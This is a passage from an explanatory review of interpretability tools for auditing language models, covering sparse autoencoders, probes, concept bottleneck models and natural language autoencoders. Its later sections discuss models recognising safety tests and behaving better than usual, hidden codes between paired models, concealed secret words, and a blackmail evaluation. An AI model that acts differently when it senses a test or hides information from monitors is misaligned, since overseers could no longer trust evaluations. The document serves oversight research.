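Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs as a source of new concepts also applies to automatic labels. In one project they describe, researchers used an SAE to find out what makes people click on news headlines, and its labels included protests, cats and economic inequality. A researcher can check each suggestion by sorting the headlines directly, so a wrong label wastes only a little effort. According to Ronge and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers have also recommended treating automatic labels as hypotheses. This reasoning supports using labels to decide what to investigate, but not relying on them in an audit finding or an automatic alarm.

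### Choosing between explanations of one activation

Even if every label were correct, the same activation could have more than one explanation. Suppose a dictionary contains a direction **f**₁ for legal language and **f**₂ for threats. It also contains **f**₃ = **f**₂ − **f**₁, which has the label "informal threats". A lawyer's threatening letter produces the activation

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2 = 2\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_3$$

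The letter can be read as containing a threat in legal language, or as being extremely legal and containing an informal threat. Both readings reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active features, so neither accuracy nor the number of features is a basis for choosing between them. A penalty on total activity would favour the first reading, which has a total of 2 instead of 3. But researchers adopted that penalty largely because it is convenient for training, and not all SAEs use it. An SAE's encoder will produce one of the two readings, but a different encoder for the same dictionary might produce the other.

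In a published SAE for Gemma 2, one feature is approximately equal to another minus about 1% of a third. The same activation can be explained with either of two pairs of these features. The labels for one pair are all about symbols, while the other pair includes a label about expressing inability. Since the two interchangeable features point in almost the same direction, this discrepancy is probably due mostly to the labels.

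One proposed solution is to choose the explanation with the shortest *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down. An efficient code gives common values shorter codes than rare ones, and a value with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose that when the legal-language feature is active, its strength is about 1 with probability 1/2 and about 2 with probability 1/16. Writing down the strength then takes 1 bit in the simpler explanation of the letter, where it is about 1, and 4 bits in the other, where it is about 2. If the rest of each explanation takes the same number of bits, the simpler one is 3 bits shorter.

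Gauderis and colleagues extend this idea from single activations to whole models. They add the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it. Researchers have the complete model and don't have to infer it from noisy data, so Gauderis and colleagues recommend setting a minimum level of faithfulness, then choosing the shortest explanation that meets it. The explanation must also contain enough detail to reconstruct each part it covers. Otherwise, "a mathematical function" would be a short and correct explanation of any network.

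The length of an explanation still depends on who is reading it. A lawyer can take in "estoppel" as one idea, while most people would need a paragraph. Giving common features short codes also favors ordinary explanations. Mentioning a feature that is active half the time takes 1 bit, but one that is active once in 10,000 texts takes about 13. If "routine file clean-up" and "destroying evidence" explain an activation equally well, the clean-up will nearly always be the shorter description. It will usually be correct, but an auditor is looking for the exceptions and would want to see both explanations.

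## Features defined in advance by a human concept

Automatic labels go wrong because a language model has to guess the meaning of a feature that has already been found. Researchers can instead start with a concept, collect examples with and without it, and look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups. The direction means whatever the examples have in common, so its quality depends on how well the researchers chose them.

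### Finding a direction for a known concept

Suppose an auditor wants a probe for harmful requests and has a set of prompts marked as harmful or harmless. The activation **a** often comes from the last token, where the model has already processed the whole prompt. From it the probe computes the probability *p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*) that the prompt is harmful. Its loss is −log *p* for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. Training reduces the average loss by repeatedly adjusting the weights:

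$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \eta\,(y - p)\,\mathbf{a}$$

Here *y* is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and η is a small step size. If a harmful prompt gets *p* = 0.2, the update adds 0.8η times its activation **a** to the weights. If it already gets 0.99, the weights barely change. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset, and they test it on prompts held out of training.

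A steering vector needs no training of this kind. The simplest recipe is the *difference in means*, the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it:

$$\mathbf{v} = \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{a}^{+}) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{a}^{-})$$

The contrasting examples should differ as little as possible apart from the concept itself. If all the harmful prompts are long and all the harmless ones are short, **v** will also reflect prompt length.

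The best direction for detecting a concept may be a bad one for steering. For example, an activation might have two numbers, where the concept adds 1 to the first and an unrelated topic adds the same random amount to both. The difference in means is (1, 0), which is what the concept adds to the activation. But the best probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the topic. Steering with (1, −1) would also lower the second number, which the concept never does. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives a similar reason for steering with an SAE's decoder directions instead of its encoder directions.

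### Probes against sparse autoencoders

If SAE units match a model's concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should learn faster and make fewer obvious mistakes than one that uses the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE units whose average activity differed most between the yes and no examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

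The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its AUC on new data. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. This can happen because the method that does best on validation data isn't always the best on new data. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced training data, and on average did worse than ordinary probes when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some training examples.

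They also tended to do worse when the text changed. One SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations, because it didn't activate on the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. Their SAE probes used each unit's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues took this approach on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens.

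*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE units, which should have favoured SAEs. The 144 training examples for each concept combined texts containing it, written by GPT-4o-mini, with the Gemma model's ordinary answers as negatives. The detection test added harder negatives that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

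| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

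The probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, much as the two-number example suggests. The two SAE rows use the same SAE. Choosing a unit by how well it detected the training examples instead of by its automatic label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic labels partly explain the poor SAE results. But counting words alone scored 0.914, so most of these concepts must have had a distinctive vocabulary. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about concepts like deception, where a lie can use the same words as the truth.

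Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve SAE steering with better labels. They used the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and matched each tag to the SAE units that were active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. Steering with the best matches in Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites, but remained below prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches per site, mostly for popular topics such as baseball, so this is an easier test than 500 concepts fixed in advance. But removing the step that checked each unit's effect on the output barely changed the results. It seems that when an SAE unit really detects a simple topic, it can often steer towards it too.

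### Harmful intent, and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, chose a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognise harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model, then tested the probes on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model past its safeguards). They also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as asking for a harmful text in capital letters. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 examples.

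Ordinary probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Probes using five or more SAE units were nearly perfect on the familiar data but transferred less well to the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed this gap but did not close it. The researchers had expected ordinary probes to win on familiar data and a small set of SAE units to hold up better on unfamiliar data, because a few clean concepts should leave less room for accidental patterns.

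The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Its other reasons included other groups' failures to steer models or remove knowledge from them using SAEs, and known faults such as absorption. The few successes seemed niche. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. It still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained failures.

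Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed part of this reasoning, arguing that even an SAE that split activations perfectly and completely into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs represent concepts crisply. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large gap still suggests that either the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE missed it.

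Both have a point, because the experiment is good evidence about which tool to use as an alarm but poor evidence about whether the SAE's units are faithful. Another participant in the discussion compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. The general should learn the troops' idea to predict what they will do, but needs examples judged by the general's own standard to find out whether they meet it. A model might likewise represent a concept of harmful intent that is close to ours but not the same, so an SAE that captured the model's concept exactly could perform worse than a probe trained on the human one.

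Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the units to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar test, but had OpenAI's o1 model, rather than a person, rank eight units by how relevant their labels were to the task. They kept the most relevant. This raised the AUC on changed text by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the change of text had lowered it.

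By December 2025 the DeepMind team had turned its change of priorities into its pragmatic programme, under which SAEs have to prove useful on tasks where researchers can measure progress.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues reconcile the failures with the successes by distinguishing tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. Detection and steering start with a concept someone has named, while discovery has to find the concept, as in the study of what makes people click on headlines. An "unknown" concept can still be a familiar one, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing beforehand that surprising headlines get more clicks.

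They offer two reasons for the split. First, an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which puts a probe on the SAE at a disadvantage. Second, an unreliable unit does less harm when researchers can check its suggestion against the texts than when they use it as an alarm.

There is fairly good evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery. In the main study, they produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and people rated those hypotheses as more helpful. A similar search through the human ratings used to train chatbots found a preference for toxic responses, which an auditor would want to know about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAE units to find that some of their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in a bracket. They fixed this before the comparison and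 acknowledge that doing so helped the ordinary probes.

However, simpler methods can discover things too. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE unit that separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 and seemed to respond mostly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts tended to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the places where it was most active also pointed to punctuation. The SAE was mainly more convenient, because it and a website for browsing its units already existed.

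The two categories also leave out a case that Marks considers more valuable than discovery, in which people know the concept but have no examples that isolate it. For example, a model that gives the answers people want to hear and one that gives the answers it has worked out will respond identically whenever the people are right. Where people can't check the answer, they can't collect examples that would separate the two models. Marks and others had shown on a small scale how features might help. They trained a classifier to guess occupations from biographies in which gender and occupation always went together, then looked through its SAE features and removed the ones about gender. This made the classifier rely less on gender, without any data that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than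 it had looked. One DeepMind researcher doubted that the problem would come up often if people put as much effort into creating the data as into interpretability.

Peng and colleagues' advice is sound for an auditor who has an outcome to explain. An auditor with a thousand transcripts labeled as sabotage or not can use an SAE to generate hypotheses about what the sabotage cases share, then check each one. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may have no such labels. Without them, the auditor has nothing to rank the SAE's units by, and a list of tens of thousands of candidate concepts is hardly easier to search than the model. SAEs were also least likely to recover rare concepts in Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data.

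### Models that have to use human concepts

Developers can build a human concept into a model instead of searching for it after training. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of human concepts from its input, then predicts the answer from that list. A model for knee X-rays might estimate how large the bone spurs are and how narrow the joint is, then add these estimates up with fixed weights to get a severity score. Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer, and the loss penalises errors in both. A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur estimate can correct it and see how the score changes.

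The model can't use information that isn't on the list, so if severity also depends on something the list omits, the model will be less accurate than an unrestricted one. Designers therefore often add a *side channel*, a set of extra numbers with no assigned meaning that also feed into the answer. This recovers accuracy, but the concepts explain less of the answer as the model relies more on the side channel.

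Extra information can also get through the concepts themselves, which researchers call *leakage*. Concept values are usually decimals rather than a plain yes or no, so small differences between them can carry this information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sports" variable that also carries hidden information about gender. For instance, a model might give 0.90 to sports articles about men and 0.95 to those about women, and later calculations could use the difference. A causal test would pass, because changing the variable would alter the answer as the explanation predicts, even though the name "sports" doesn't cover everything the variable represents. Good accuracy from a bottleneck model could therefore mean either that the list of concepts is sufficient or that the concepts leak.

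Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, scaled this design up to a general language model, Steerling-8B. No list of concepts existed for the range of text that language models learn from, so they extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to mark more than a trillion tokens of text. Steerling is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in masked words, and its concept layer sits between the main network and the output. The score ℓ for each possible output token *y* is an exact sum:

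$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the part of the score that no concept accounts for. Because the model actually computes the score this way, removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount. With post-hoc tools such as SAEs, this isn't guaranteed.

The concept layer reduced Steerling's ability modestly. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, but that comparison mixes the effects of the concept layer and less training. In a cleaner comparison of models trained with and without the layer at many sizes, the layer imposed a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. Larger models also routed more of their predictions through the concepts.

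*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), an outside examination of Steerling, confirms that the model's predictions depend substantially on its human-supervised concepts, but only on a small fraction of them. Restricting the model to a tight bottleneck made its predictions worse, and the paper doesn't recommend this for practical use. Steerling also has about 101,000 concepts without assigned meanings, and an auditor would have to worry about what passes through them.

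The exact sum also covers only the last step. If Steerling answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas, the sum might show that a concept for Texas cities raised the score of "Austin". It wouldn't show how the main network got from Dallas to that concept, which is what the attribution graph was meant to show. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable. Because the concepts come from marking documents, one called "deception" would probably track a topic, as the SAE features with that label seemed to do in the Secret Hitler game.

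### Detecting a missing concept

A bottleneck model's designers need a way to notice that their list of concepts is incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose looking for known concepts whose relationship stops making sense. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. Getting closer to one pole should mean getting further from the other, but in the paper's round-world model, going deeper underground shortens both distances. Because the traveller has no concept of depth, the two familiar concepts seem to contradict each other.

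To detect this in a network, the researchers train a bottleneck model, an SAE and an ordinary classifier on the same activations. The ordinary classifier shows which directions in the activations would change its answer in borderline cases. They then measure how similar two concepts are by whether they push that answer the same way. A pair of known concepts, 1 and 2, is *frustrated* by an SAE direction 3 if

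$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{13}\,S_{23})$$

where *Z* is the similarity of the two known concepts and *S* is the similarity of each to the SAE direction. In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so *Z* is negative. Depth opposes both, so the product of the two *S* values is positive, and the signs disagree. The overall score takes the strongest such conflict for each pair of known concepts and averages over the pairs.

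In 50 simulations of each world, the score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, where depth has no effect on the distances (*p* = 0.005). Ordinary geometric similarity, which ignores the classifier's answer, didn't distinguish the two (*p* = 0.12). Parisini and colleagues also report detecting frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the known ones were arranged.

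An auditor might apply the method to "does what the user asked" and "raises concerns", two concepts on the list that usually oppose each other. If an unnamed direction is associated with more of both, it could reflect the model recognising a test and behaving better than usual. But disagreeing signs don't prove that anything is wrong. The hours a person spends on work, sleep and leisure can all be negatively correlated with each other because a day has only 24 hours. The method also depends on the SAE having found the missing direction, and someone still has to work out what that direction means.

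### Naming afterwards, and checking that people agree

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) finds concepts in a trained model instead of listing them in advance. It trains an SAE on the activations of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and names each unit by comparing it with CLIP's representations of a large vocabulary. It then builds a bottleneck model from the named units. This method doesn't require people to label images with concepts, and its units reflect what CLIP represents rather than what the bottleneck model's designers expected. The risk is that the names may be inaccurate, because a concept with no good word in the vocabulary still gets the nearest one. When a concept is chosen in advance, someone has at least picked its name deliberately.

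Whichever comes first, a name is useful to an auditor only if different people apply it in the same way. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, borrow a standard for this from social science, where researchers write down a definition, have people apply it independently and measure their agreement with Cohen's κ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

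Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each flag 10 of 100 transcripts as manipulative, and 5 of those transcripts are flagged by both. They agree on 90 transcripts, but they would agree on 82 by chance, so κ is only 0.44. Wang and colleagues require 0.70, which in this example means the two people must have at least 8 flagged transcripts in common.

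They also require a feature to do more than restate the answer. "Mentions sports terminology" is easy to apply, but it explains little about why a text counts as being about sports. They therefore keep a new feature only if it improves predictions on held-out text beyond what the earlier features achieve.

In one system, a language model is given pairs of similar texts with opposite outcomes and proposes a rule that separates them, such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative". A different model applies the same rule independently, and the system drops the rule if agreement between the two models (κ) is below 0.70. Across ten classification tasks, the surviving features predicted about as well as those of an earlier bottleneck method for text. In checks with 232 people, they also produced higher agreement than the earlier method's features and seemed less like restatements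 of the answer.

However, the people agreed with each other less than the language models did. On one set of features for science and technology news, κ was about 0.36 higher between models than between people. Two models trained on much the same text may share an interpretation that people don't, so an auditor should check at least some definitions with human annotators.

High agreement also doesn't mean that the audited model uses the concept. Wang and colleagues define features of texts, not activations, and present their standard as an addition to tests of faithfulness. For example, everyone might agree on which transcripts mention a deadline, but those transcripts might contain more sabotage only because tasks with deadlines happen to be harder.

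## Describing activations in plain language

Probes detect only concepts chosen in advance, and SAE units need labels afterwards. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is meant to avoid both problems by translating an activation directly into a paragraph of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

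### From activation to text and back

The model under study stays fixed. The NLA consists of two modified copies of it:

1. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short snippets.
2. The *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. It has only the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula converts its own final activation into an estimate of the original.

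If **h** is the activation, *z* the description and AR the reconstructor, the loss is the average squared error of the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

With **h̄** as the average activation, variance explained is:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2}$$

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. Claude sees only the text, so these summaries are guesses about what the model's activations contain. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor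 to produce the activation from the summary. This typically brings variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

The two copies then train together. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount and calculate how the error changes. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.35, so the last two become more likely and the first two less likely. This stage raised the variance explained to 0.6–0.8.

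The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. Two copies of a language model could settle on a code in which "purple" stands for legal language. The warm start gives them plain English to begin with, and a penalty discourages them from drifting away from it. Apart from a rescaling of the error, training maximises

$$-\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\mathrm{AV}, \mathrm{AV}_{\text{start}})$$

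where AV stands for the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word, AV with the subscript "start" for those it had after the warm start, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though variance explained kept rising.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

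### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle also reads activations and writes text, but it answers a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as whether a film review is positive. At each placeholder, they add an activation **v** from the other model to the oracle's own activation **h**, scaled to the same length:

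$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about the instructions a model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training the oracle takes about 10 processor-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, much less than training an NLA.

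Oracles can retrieve information that isn't in the text. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

The question can also bias the oracle's answer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained their oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

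An NLA receives no question, so a mention of Russian in its description is better evidence that the activation contains something about Russian. But an auditor can't direct an NLA to the property they care about, and the description might never mention that property.

### Whether the text reflects the activation

Researchers can test a description by editing it and observing what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme.

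The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's activation. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

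A direction built from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely in any context. A similar effect is less likely to explain the result of another edit, made in a toy task where the user asked for an odd number, the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude gave even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although neither word refers to odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

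They also looked for hidden codes in the descriptions. If the reconstructor relied on private meanings of particular words or their order, rewording a description should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French caused only small drops in variance explained, and the drops didn't grow during training. Hidden codes remain possible, though. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed them in an artificial setting where the right answers were known.

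Another worry is that an NLA only infers the surrounding text from an activation and summarises it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The verbalizers had trained only with the original models. The copies then received identical prompts that contained none of these words. Where the text was the same, the NLA named the copy's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text couldn't explain this difference, so the NLA must have used information in the activations.

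In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. This recovered the secret word for most of their models and could reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning before the model had written anything.

NLAs can also bring out knowledge that a model has but can't readily report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of an old book, and the native language of someone writing in English. It guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself with almost all of the 32 ways of asking. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so these tests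 would reveal little about it.

### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many *confabulations*, or fluent but false claims. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified the theme of a passage about Korean historical records but named a source the passage never mentioned. In Anthropic's checks of this NLA, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% about people or other entities and 24% about details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

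Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because those claims were more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction of the activation more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

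This advice is less helpful when an audit finding depends on a detail. A theme such as "something about concealment" might be reliable, but an investigator may need to know whether the model meant to delete a log or only noticed that one was missing. The accuracy figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model was planning.

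Some of the falsehoods may come from Claude's guesses in the warm start. The experiment *How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed these guesses and then trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. In one version, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this statement within 100 steps, presumably because an identical sentence in every summary uses up words without helping to identify the activation.

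Replacing the guesses with deliberately false statements had a much longer-lasting effect. After training, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% from an NLA with normal summaries, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. Training also reduced the normal NLA's share of plausible claims, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the last snippet of a description, which covers the final token, accounts for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Even the summaries that were supposed to be entirely false usually quoted that token correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the last snippet still explained 67% of the variance. The rest of the text could therefore be largely wrong without affecting the reconstruction much.

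*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested whether another verbalizer's descriptions were grounded in the activation by reversing important claims in them. Only about 2% of the claims showed signs of being grounded. That is a lower bound, because the test can easily miss grounded claims.

The Claude NLA was much more accurate than the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, so better models may produce better descriptions. But it explained less of the variance (0.61), so an auditor choosing between the two by variance explained would have picked the Qwen NLA, which made more false claims.

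### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, even if it never mentions the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this *unverbalized evaluation awareness* in Claude Opus 4.6:

1. They collected transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine tests of capability, along with ordinary conversations and coding sessions for comparison.
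2. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens in Claude's responses and generated an NLA description for each.
3. A grading model checked whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. It agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.
4. A transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions did. A different grader looked for awareness in Claude's own words.

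The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this as the approximate rate of false alarms. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Claude's own words showed no awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the measure flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

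A transcript counts if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the measure is sensitive to rare grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate on ordinary conversations is therefore more reassuring than the 97% agreement.

The measure can also miss Claude's awareness that it is being tested. In an evaluation that gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude voiced this suspicion more often than the NLA measure detected it. The suspicious passage is a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens may miss it. But even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't mention a test, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

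They made two further checks by changing conditions that should affect Claude's suspicion. First, they steered Claude with the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. Steering towards testing increased the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away reduced it. Second, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, one multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

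Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between evaluations and ordinary use, but object that it might not be a belief about being tested. It could instead represent an artificial-looking prompt or the formatting of a benchmark. Rewriting a prompt to be more realistic changes those properties too, so the measure of awareness would fall either way. Some of the descriptions counted as awareness fit this reading well, such as one that called a task "consistent with swebench task format".

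The steering check is harder to explain by formatting alone, because the matched prompts differed in whether they mentioned that Claude was being tested. But the direction found from those prompts might represent testing as a topic rather than Claude's belief that it is being tested, much as SAE features labelled "deception" seemed to track stories about deception. A better experiment would separate the two by using artificial-looking prompts that come from real work and natural-looking prompts that Claude has good reason to think are tests.

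An auditor needs to know whether Claude only recognises a familiar question format or behaves well because it believes someone is testing it. In the first case, its good behaviour may well continue outside the test, but in the second, the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The NLA measure is useful for comparing evaluations and finding the least realistic ones, as its inventors suggest, but a score of 26% doesn't mean that Claude is 26% sure it is in a test.

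### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld think the same gap affects NLA descriptions in general. They imagine a description in which the first part is that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part *identifies* the activation and may be enough for the reconstructor. The second *characterises* it by describing what it does in the model.

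If the second part of a description adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it wouldn't affect the score. Replacing it with a false statement, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only by changing the reconstructed activation, and could bring that activation closer to the original. Reconstruction therefore tests whether a description picks out the right activation, but doesn't test whether its claims about the activation's role are true.

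Šekrst and Geld argue that the edits to "rabbit" and "reward" don't answer this, even though changing those words changed the reconstruction and Claude's behaviour. The evidence, they say, came from steering Claude and observing the result, which is separate from the reconstruction score. They also say that steering with the edited text may work much like adding a sentence to the prompt. Claude might respond to "even numbers are penalized" whether it is introduced by steering or in the prompt, and that response wouldn't show that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

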